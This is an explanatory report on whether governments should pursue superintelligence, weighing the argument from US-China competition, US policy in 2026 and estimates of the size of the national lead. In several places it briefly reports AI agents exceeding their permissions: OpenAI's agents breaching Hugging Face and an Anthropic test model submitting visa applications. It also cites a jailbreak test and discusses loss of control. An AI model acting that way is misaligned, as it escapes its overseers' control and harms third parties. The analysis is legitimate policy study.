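# Should governments pursue superintelligence? The arguments from national competition and from risk

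## What it means for a government to pursue superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion and the design of further AI. Philosophers and computer scientists were long the main people to discuss the idea, but it now concerns governments too. The United States and China compete for leadership in the most advanced AI, and since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI of every kind. People who want their government to move fast fear that a hostile state will build superintelligence first, while others fear that whoever builds it first will be unable to control it.

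### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers. They feed the program examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to the target. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of a text and then, in further rounds of training, to follow instructions and complete tasks. Engineers can only partly work out from the numbers what a model has learned to do, and much of the worry about AI begins there. A developer can turn a model into an agent by connecting it to a browser or a command line and letting it take many steps on its own.

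Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A bill now before Congress, for example, would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Governments care about compute because it is physical, so they can count, subsidise or withhold chips and power plants more easily than ideas.

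Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary now. The companies that build these models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) are called frontier developers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, which is a fixed standard. Superintelligence would be well beyond AGI. The difference matters for policy because AGI, or something short of it, would be enough to disrupt the labour market, while people who claim that one country could impose its will on all the others usually assume much more capable AI.

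Recursive self-improvement is the proposed route to superintelligence. If AI systems can do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a developer could run thousands of automated researchers at once, and each generation might speed up the development of the next. It is unclear how quickly this would happen, because research also requires experiments, which need compute.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Misalignment often occurs without loss of control. For example, a badly aligned chatbot can be a nuisance or cause a scandal while its maker is still able to switch it off. Even a perfectly aligned system could do great harm if its user intends harm.

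In late 2026, frontier models converse, write working software and carry out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision. The US government uses two of them, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, in a portal where people ask about public services in plain language, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* mentions plans to add transactions such as passport renewal. This independence has also led to failures. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes as the first in a run of such incidents. Current models do too many kinds of work to fit the "narrow" stage of single-task systems, below AGI and superintelligence, where Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* still places them. But they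 are not far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks either, and whether the best of them count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads "most cognitive work".

### Four aims under one slogan

A politician who calls for the country to win the race to superintelligence may want any of four things.

The broadest aim is general leadership in AI. A government with this aim wants its companies, universities and armed forces to be ahead in the field as a whole, including research, sales, chips and everyday use. President Donald Trump's order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a clear example. It opens by claiming that US leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". A country could achieve all of this even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

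Acceleration is narrower. The government helps private developers go faster, mostly by removing obstacles. In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), Trump attributed the US lead to the talent of its industry and to his refusal to stifle that industry with "overly burdensome regulation". The companies choose what to build, so if one of them is trying to build superintelligence, a government that accelerates its work is helping to build it, whether or not any official decided that this was a good idea.

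In a state project, the government makes the decisions, pays for the work, directs it and owns the result, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The closest American case so far is the Genesis Mission, though it is only loosely comparable. Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, but the tasks it sets are more modest. The Department of Energy must identify federal computing resources, such as the supercomputers at national laboratories, and catalogue datasets that researchers could use with AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The administration expects gains in materials, semiconductors, quantum applications and energy. These are tools for science, and none of the tasks amounts to building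 a superintelligence.

Preparedness means getting ready because somebody else may build superintelligence. A government can harden its networks, monitor rivals, protect its own developers from theft and plan for emergencies without wanting superintelligence to exist. Part of the June 2026 order fits this description, although it was written with present-day AI in mind. The version in the Federal Register (2026) makes it US policy to modernise government and private information systems and "harden them against external threats", and to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Because the same order also serves acceleration, readers could easily mistake the case for either aim for a case for both.

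The threat of AI-driven hacking supports some government aims for AI much more strongly than others. Suppose a rival state will soon have AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than American defenders can fix them. This is already a strong argument for preparedness, because hospitals, banks and power companies should repair their systems now whether the attacker built its AI, bought it or stole it. The threat supports accelerating American AI development only if faster American models would reach defenders before attackers, the rival would not steal them, and they would not escape control, which nobody can simply assume after the Hugging Face breach. The case for a state project to build superintelligence also requires that only a superintelligence can defend against another, and that the government could keep control of its own. The threat gives little support to the aim of general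 leadership in AI, since a country that uses AI everywhere also has more systems to attack. A person can therefore accept the hacking argument in full, support all spending on network defence, and consistently oppose the other three aims.

### The order that renamed AI

The US government has made it harder to tell what it means for a government to pursue superintelligence by changing its term for artificial intelligence. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the country should say "super intelligence" instead, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

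Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text of the order. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes are exempt, and agencies need not rewrite older regulations, orders or contracts. Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already covers with "artificial intelligence". That includes any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition is wide enough to cover spam filters and software that suggests films.

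Section 3 also orders work on a better definition. The president's science and technology assistant had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The draft had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, list the changes that other statutes would need, and recommend any further executive action. No draft had become public by early December, but one may exist. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order does not say whether the White House will publish it. The firm also stressed that the order does little for now. The order puts no duty on private parties and contains no penalty, and only Congress can change the statutory definition.

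Trump has gone further than the order in promoting the term. After the midterm elections in November, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

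The White House made a serious case for a new name in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk. It argued that "artificial intelligence" suggests the mere imitation or automation of human thought, and that the systems of 2026 do more than this. That may well be right, but the new name already had another meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The term now has three meanings. Researchers still use it for AI far beyond human ability. Section 3 of the order uses it for all AI. Section 1 uses it for something in between, frontier systems that "amplify human ingenuity", and the draft legislation was supposed to reflect this last meaning.

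Because of this confusion, a promise to lead the world in Super Intelligence may mean general leadership in AI, which few Americans would object to, or building machines that outthink everyone, which many would. Support for the first can then be mistaken for support for the second. The confusion could also make a ban too broad. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, has called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, plainly in the older sense. Landes notes that such a ban would need a statute that first defines the category. If Congress wrote the order's present definition into law and then banned "super intelligence" without narrowing it, the ban would also cover spam filters.

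A government office can have superintelligence in its name without pursuing it. In November the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose job, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. This is ordinary law enforcement, which would be needed even if superintelligence were impossible.

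From here on, this report uses "superintelligence", written as one word, only in its older sense. The capitalised "Super Intelligence" is the US government's term for AI in general.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to his post as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Nobody can continue to lead in a technology that does not exist, so "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, and the declared aim is to lead in that.

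Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, leads the Force. He has defended its aim by arguing that not being first would raise the risks from adversaries. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Two outsiders also take part: the venture capitalist David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy earlier in Trump's term, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

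According to press reports, the charter calls for a report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and of attempts to bypass their safeguards. The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, dates the 120-day window from that day, which makes the report due around 12 February 2027.

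At the same meeting, the members commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", the topic closest to loss of control. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said that Sacks would lead the risk study and that the Force had set up three committees. Michael's committee covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. Michael's committee is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

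That week, the leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's first case was an Anthropic model under test that had submitted visa applications. It is less clear how the warning would be enforced. Clayton has named the FTC and the Justice Department as enforcers, but the White House account of the meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

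Neither the report nor the study had appeared by early December. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits. In the most concrete interim result, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

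The Force's work so far has mostly been preparedness and light oversight, although its slogan is about leadership. None of its published tasks directs anyone to build superintelligence. The United States could still end up pursuing superintelligence through acceleration, if the companies it helps are working toward it.

### Five tests for a policy goal

Each of the four aims needs its own defence, and the same five questions can be put to all of them.

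1. Does the end have a clear definition? When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the decade was out, anyone could tell what would count as success. General leadership in AI has no such finish line, so a government can always claim to be ahead, or to be in danger of falling behind, and can justify nearly any measure with either claim. Building superintelligence has an end point only if someone can say how to measure "far better" and "nearly all". Preparedness does best here, because a government can set concrete targets, such as how quickly a company must report a breach.

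2. Can government action bring the end about? The comparison to make is with what would have happened anyway. If private developers would have kept the lead without help, the help achieved nothing. And if one state's effort makes its rival speed up by the same amount, both arrive sooner and neither has gained on the other.

3. Is it better than the alternatives? Advocates of speed tend to compare their policy with defeat by a rival, and opponents tend to compare theirs with a world in which everyone stops. Both are choosing a convenient baseline. The fair comparison is with the best of the other feasible options, which may include slower development at home, an agreement with the rival, or heavy spending on defence and none on speed.

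4. Do the people who bear the risk find it acceptable? A loss of control would not stop at the border of the country that caused it, so those people include foreigners with no vote in the matter. Polls give only a rough idea even of domestic opinion. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cited, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. That is evidence of unease about AI as people know it. It doesn't tell us what chance of catastrophe, if any, they would accept in return for national leadership.

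5. Has someone with the right to decide approved it? A president can rename things within the executive branch and ask his own officials for a report. A state project to build superintelligence would need money from Congress, and a goal that puts the whole population at risk arguably needs an open vote even where no statute demands one. The Force has already met a version of this objection. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation behind it, as Hindustan Times reported. Against a task force that writes a report, the complaint is fairly weak. It would be much stronger against acceleration, where companies could reach superintelligence with federal help before any legislature had voted on whether to build it.

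## The argument from national competition, premise by premise

Most people who want a government to pursue superintelligence give competition between states as their reason. Few of them set the argument out in full, but it needs six premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence fairly soon.
2. Whoever has it first will gain large and lasting power.
3. A rival will build it whatever we do.
4. A rival's victory would be much worse than ours.
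5. Government action can change who is first.
6. The danger added by going faster is smaller than the danger of losing.

If all six premises are true, the government should help its country build superintelligence first. In the American debate, "we" are the United States and its allies, and the rival is China. A Chinese official could use the same premises with the countries swapped.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so doubts about them compound. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six hold is 0.8^6, or about 26%. That can still be enough to justify going faster, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. But it depends on how much danger the extra speed adds.

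The best policy also depends on which premise fails. If being first brings no lasting power, the money would do more good helping factories and hospitals use AI than developing the most advanced systems. If the rival would hold back when the government does, restraint or an agreement may work.

### The case as its advocates make it

President Trump's version of the argument is "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known long form in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He claimed that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had in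 the Gulf War of 1991, when its better sensors and guided weapons helped it destroy one of the world's largest armies while losing very few soldiers. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a country that is well ahead can spend some of its time on alignment without falling behind.

According to Townhall (2026), Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, makes the broader claim that "not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks" and that being first would help the government address them. He was speaking of AI in general, and he is probably right about some risks. A government whose companies have the best hacking model can repair its networks before anybody attacks them. His claim is much weaker for loss of control, because the first country to build a more capable system is also the first to find out whether it can control that system.

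In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that danger and wants developers to slow down, but he thinks democracies can slow only by as much as they lead. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in *The Race to What?*, by the education writer Stefan Bauschard, 2026). Amodei argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are taking care to prevent. If those projects avoided the risks, he adds, the Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

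Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and democracies hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese developers catch up with the help of American chips, and authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest and rejects the picture of a race with a finish line. The contest is over who has the most capable models, who uses them best at home, who sells them to the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable while the economy changes.

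Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with the Chinese developers that these policies would hold back. Other American companies have had a similar interest for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms used the fear of China to win military work and resist regulation. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind. A company's interest is a good reason to check its premises against other evidence, though it doesn't make them false.

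### How AI would become national power

Premise 2 needs an explanation of how a computer program could give one state power over others. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a think-tank report from August 2026, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI arrives. It mainly cautions that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state gains power when AI does a specific task that affects its rivals, and does it cheaply enough to be worthwhile. Superintelligence would do more tasks, but its owner would still have to put it to work. People usually propose five ways to do this.

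Cyber operations are the shortest route. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack by itself. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. But an attacker also needs enough compute to run many copies, a way to reach the target, and an aim that disruption can achieve. It's easier to turn off a power station than to make a country surrender. Defenders also reduce the attacker's advantage each time they repair a flaw.

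Weapons are the second route, since AI could shorten the research behind new ones and improve the software in existing ones. Anthropic expects a regime to field a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks. This is plausible for drones the army already owns. Bauschard objects that building more drones takes minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines, which a high benchmark score does not produce. The Second World War gives his point some support. At the war's height, Allied factories produced over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers, according to a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs.

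In intelligence work, AI could read intercepted messages, compare satellite images and advise leaders on strategy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" giving such strategic advice. A state would still need satellites, informants and intercepts to collect the information that AI analyzes. Its leaders would also have to trust the advice enough to act on it, and have the means to act.

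Economic growth is slower but could matter more in the end. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), White House economists cite the economist Robin Hanson's claim that machines able to perform every human task would bring explosive growth, but the economists exclude AGI from their own analysis. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explores how such growth could shift the balance of power. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an early lead widens by itself, and the leader could eventually produce over 99% of world output without attacking other countries.

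Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y, because a richer country can pay for more robots and automated researchers. Then dY/dt = aY², and output after t years is Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output. Let country A start at 120 and country B at 100, with a = 0.001, so they initially grow at 12% and 10% a year. After five years A has 300 and B has 200. After eight years A has 3,000 and B has 500, so A, which started 20% ahead, now has six times B's output. If both had grown at the same steady rate, A would still be 20% ahead. The formula gives A infinite output a few months later, so it cannot describe a real economy for long.

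This route also depends the most on the rest of society. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* says that labour-market structure, fiscal capacity, financial markets and social readiness matter as much as having frontier models. A country that invents the best model but then spends ten years arguing about who may use it could lose to one that licenses or copies the model.

The last route is faster AI research, and the others partly depend on it. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. If this recursive self-improvement continues, a developer that is a few months ahead today could soon be ahead by what would take years at today's pace. The developer would need chips for experiments, electricity for the chips, and protection against theft. It would also need each generation of AI to be honest about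 the next one, since people could not check all the work.

### Premise 2: does first place bring lasting power?

Theorists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The claim that superintelligence would give a state such a lead is far stronger than premise 2 needs, because a state could gain a great deal of power and still be unable to give orders to China or the United States. But much of the argument's urgency comes from this stronger claim. If getting superintelligence second meant only a few bad years, a government could reasonably accept that in exchange for more safety.

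Whether a lead becomes decisive depends mostly on whether it lasts longer than the leader needs to turn better AI into something that a rival cannot resist. Two years, the largest lead Anthropic hopes for, would be ample time for a campaign of cyberattacks but probably too little to rebuild a country's industry. A lead of a few months would leave time for little besides cyber operations and more AI research. So premise 2 is most plausible when it relies on recursive self-improvement, which could lengthen the lead while the leader uses it.

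Nuclear weapons are a problem for Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, because China has them and Iraq did not. To impose its will on China, the United States would have to find and disable nearly every Chinese missile and submarine, or shoot down any missiles that were left. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could do this with better sensors, tiny drones and stronger missile defences. It might be able to design these, but somebody would still have to build and deploy them in large numbers while China watched, with every reason to stop the work.

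The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* goes further and denies that any single threshold gives a decisive advantage. On this view, the gains go to whoever spreads AI through the economy first, and China is well placed to do that. It accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and builds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

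Advocates can grant much of this. Anthropic itself writes that "intelligence alone is not sufficient" and that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. It still ranks intelligence as the most important front, because better models bring new military capabilities and attract customers. A bolder reply is that a superintelligence could solve the industrial problem too, by designing better factories and the robots to run them. That may be true in the long run, but the reply works only if the rival stays behind in AI while the leader builds those factories. The first ones would need existing machines, suppliers and power lines, and China has plenty of all three.

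A leader might also lose its lead because rivals copy its technology. Forethought considered several objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, and found this one fairly convincing. RAND, the research institute, has proposed a framework for judging when economic feedback turns an early technological lead into a lasting limit on what a rival can do. For that to happen, the leader would have to earn money or productive capacity from its better models and reinvest it faster than rivals could copy the models. RAND warns that a government can overreact to a lead that will soon vanish or ignore one that is about to become permanent.

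The weak form of premise 2 is easy to accept. First access to very capable AI would give a state real power, at least in cyber operations. The strong form is possible but unproven. It depends on self-improvement that is both fast and controllable, and nobody has yet seen such a process run to completion.

### Who controls the winner's machine?

Premise 2 assumes that someone can "have" superintelligence the way they might have a bomb or an oil field. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else. He accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state.

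This criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, whose passage on China covers both cases. He says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, then asks what happens "even if they avoid those risks". But the criticism is sound when applied to the general argument. If the first superintelligence doesn't obey its builders, the winning state gains nothing and may be its first victim. A rival that failed to control its system would cause much the same disaster, so which country builds superintelligence first matters mainly if the builder can control it. Anyone who uses premise 2 therefore has to say how likely that control is, and whether racing makes it less likely.

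The advocates' best reply is that a lead makes success more likely. Anthropic argues that if a rival were close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A country with a comfortable lead would have time to stop and check its models. Amodei made a similar point to ChinaTalk in early 2025, arguing that two equally matched rivals would both keep pushing ahead with development.

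The reply assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implied answer was as far ahead as possible. She notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. If no lead feels large enough, the leader will never take the time for alignment that the lead was supposed to provide. Advocates could meet this objection by stating in advance how large a lead they would need before slowing down and what they would do with the time.

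### Premise 3: will a rival build it whatever we do?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America should slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. He adds that many of the people who tell him this begin by saying they are not experts on China.

The words "whatever we do" make premise 3 very strong, because it has to hold whether the United States races, slows down or offers a deal. Anthropic's account of Chinese progress gives some reason to doubt it. Anthropic credits Chinese developers with great talent, but says they stay close to the frontier by getting round export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If so, a slower American frontier would leave them less to copy, but would also give them time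 to catch up by their own efforts. The net effect of an American slowdown therefore depends on how much of their progress comes from copying.

This premise is also hard to reconcile with premise 5. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor under American control in whether China closes the gap. If he is right, American policy can greatly affect Chinese progress, and it is false that China will build superintelligence on the same schedule whatever Washington does. Advocates can repair the argument by claiming only that China will eventually build it and that policy can delay this. This version is more plausible, but it most directly supports withholding chips. Speeding up American developers would need a separate defence.

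China may not be running the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing along other lines of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Thompson notes that several experts long insisted that the Chinese government and laboratories did not take AGI very seriously. Advocates can reasonably reply that what matters is how Beijing would act once superintelligence looked near. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, shares that view. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. But that rival, unlike the one in premise 3, would be racing because we had, so a government that speeds up may create the competitor it feared.

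Beijing's public statements fit either reading. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that scaremongering and ruthless rivalry serve nobody's interest. President Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control. In September, China's minister of state security named Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI cyber model as examples of new threats to his country. He seems to see an American lead as a threat, roughly as Amodei sees a Chinese one.

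### Premise 4: would a rival's victory be much worse?

The Chinese state already uses AI to censor speech, and in Xinjiang its security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities. Anthropic points out that dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and that some of those people may refuse. Capable AI could replace them. A Chinese government with superintelligence might then be able to stay in power indefinitely and help friendly governments do the same. This is a serious reason for anyone who values political freedom to prefer an American lead.

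Whether it is "much worse" depends on what the American victory would look like. The Decoder reports that Amodei worries about democracies too. He thinks they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens. He also fears that a handful of people could one day command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. If the safeguards he wants are in place, premise 4 is strong for people in democracies. Without them, the choice is between a foreign government that nobody can remove and a domestic one that may become impossible to remove. Citizens of other countries would have even less say over an American superintelligence, and Sullivan and Feldman admit that such a concentration of power would make many governments uneasy.

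The evidence for Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would be more careless about safety is mixed. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures measure openness and protection against misuse, but they are little evidence of whether a model will escape its developer's control. In the best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. American developers may simply report more of their failures, but the public record doesn't show that they can be trusted to control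 a superintelligence.

The comparison also has to include the risks of trying to win. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei's case against China raises the risk of war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collects papers by security experts who debate whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race. Advocates can reply that weakness also invites war. That is often true of military weakness, but it is a reason to keep up with Chinese drones and cyber weapons, which a country could do without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

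### Three questions that change the best policy

Sullivan and Feldman do not try to settle which premises are true. They ask what Washington should do under each combination of answers to three questions:

- Will progress lead to superintelligence, or to AI that is impressive but uneven and eventually hits limits?
- Can rivals copy breakthroughs quickly?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate and sell cheaply later?

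Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible worlds. Superintelligence is achievable in four of them, and the recommended policy differs greatly even among those four.

| Can rivals copy quickly? | Is China racing? | Policy that Sullivan and Feldman favour or consider |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Consider a state-led mobilisation like the Manhattan Project; push export controls to the limit; protect models from theft; work with China on loss of control |
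| No | No | Keep the frontier secure and research spending high, without an emergency effort; slow down where safety needs time; share access with allies |
| Yes | Yes | Race defensively; build up cyber, biological and infrastructure defences; cooperate to keep the technology from rogue states and terrorists |
| Yes | No | Holding back becomes more attractive but risks a secret Chinese effort; use any short lead to strengthen defences and safeguards |

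Only the first row closely matches the competition argument. In that row, superintelligence is achievable, the lead lasts because copying is hard, and the rival is already racing. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman consider a mutual agreement to limit development plausible, though fragile. In the second row, the United States is alone at the frontier, so a government that accelerated anyway would be taking risks with no rival to beat. In the third row, rivals would soon copy whatever a single national champion built, which weakens the case for having one.

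If superintelligence is out of reach, the case for unlimited spending on frontier AI mostly disappears. If China is racing and copying is difficult, Sullivan and Feldman expect a long, hard contest in innovation. They would fund research below emergency levels and invest for the long term in robotics and advanced manufacturing. If copying is easy, they put more weight on getting American systems adopted abroad before Chinese ones. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* also distinguishes between futures with and without superintelligence. Many leaders of frontier laboratories expect more compute and data to keep improving performance, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years, but the effect on geopolitics depends on whether they are right.

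Since nobody knows which world this is, Sullivan and Feldman prefer measures that help in most of them: chips and energy, manufacturing, basic research, talent, risk management and alliances. This approach is sensible, and very different from a programme to build superintelligence as fast as possible. They also admit that the three answers can change. Export controls can make copying harder, and what China does will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. A government that acts as if it were in the world described in the first row may help bring that world about.

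Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage within each world. It could just as well be a fourth question, because the answer changes the best policy at least as much as the answers to the other three. Suppose copying is hard, China is racing and the United States builds superintelligence first, but its engineers cannot control the system. The mobilisation in the first row would then have hastened disaster, and the best policy would have been to slow both countries down.

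## How large national leads are and what governments add to them

The United States is ahead of China in frontier AI, and most careful measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind. The competition argument also relies on its fifth premise, that a government can change who is first. Whether it can depends on how big the lead is, how hard China is trying to close it, and how much government money or rules can change the lead.

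### Measuring the lead

The smallest estimate comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. People usually quote this 39-point gap as 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win as often as before, but the percentage would fall to 1.6%.

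Under the chess formula, a player who is d points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games. With a 39-point lead, voters would therefore prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is close to a tie, but many voters ask things that both models can answer well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can tune their models specifically to do well on Arena.

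The gap is wider on harder tests, sometimes for the same model. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking and beat it at building web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That same month the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills and placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder describes one of their tests, which uses 41 flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code and tracks how far a model gets towards a working attack.

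Many evaluators prefer to express the lead in time. They test a Chinese model and look up when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures are imprecise because a Chinese model's score can fall between those of two American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It was eight months behind if GPT-5 counts as its equal, or five if Gemini 3 Pro does.

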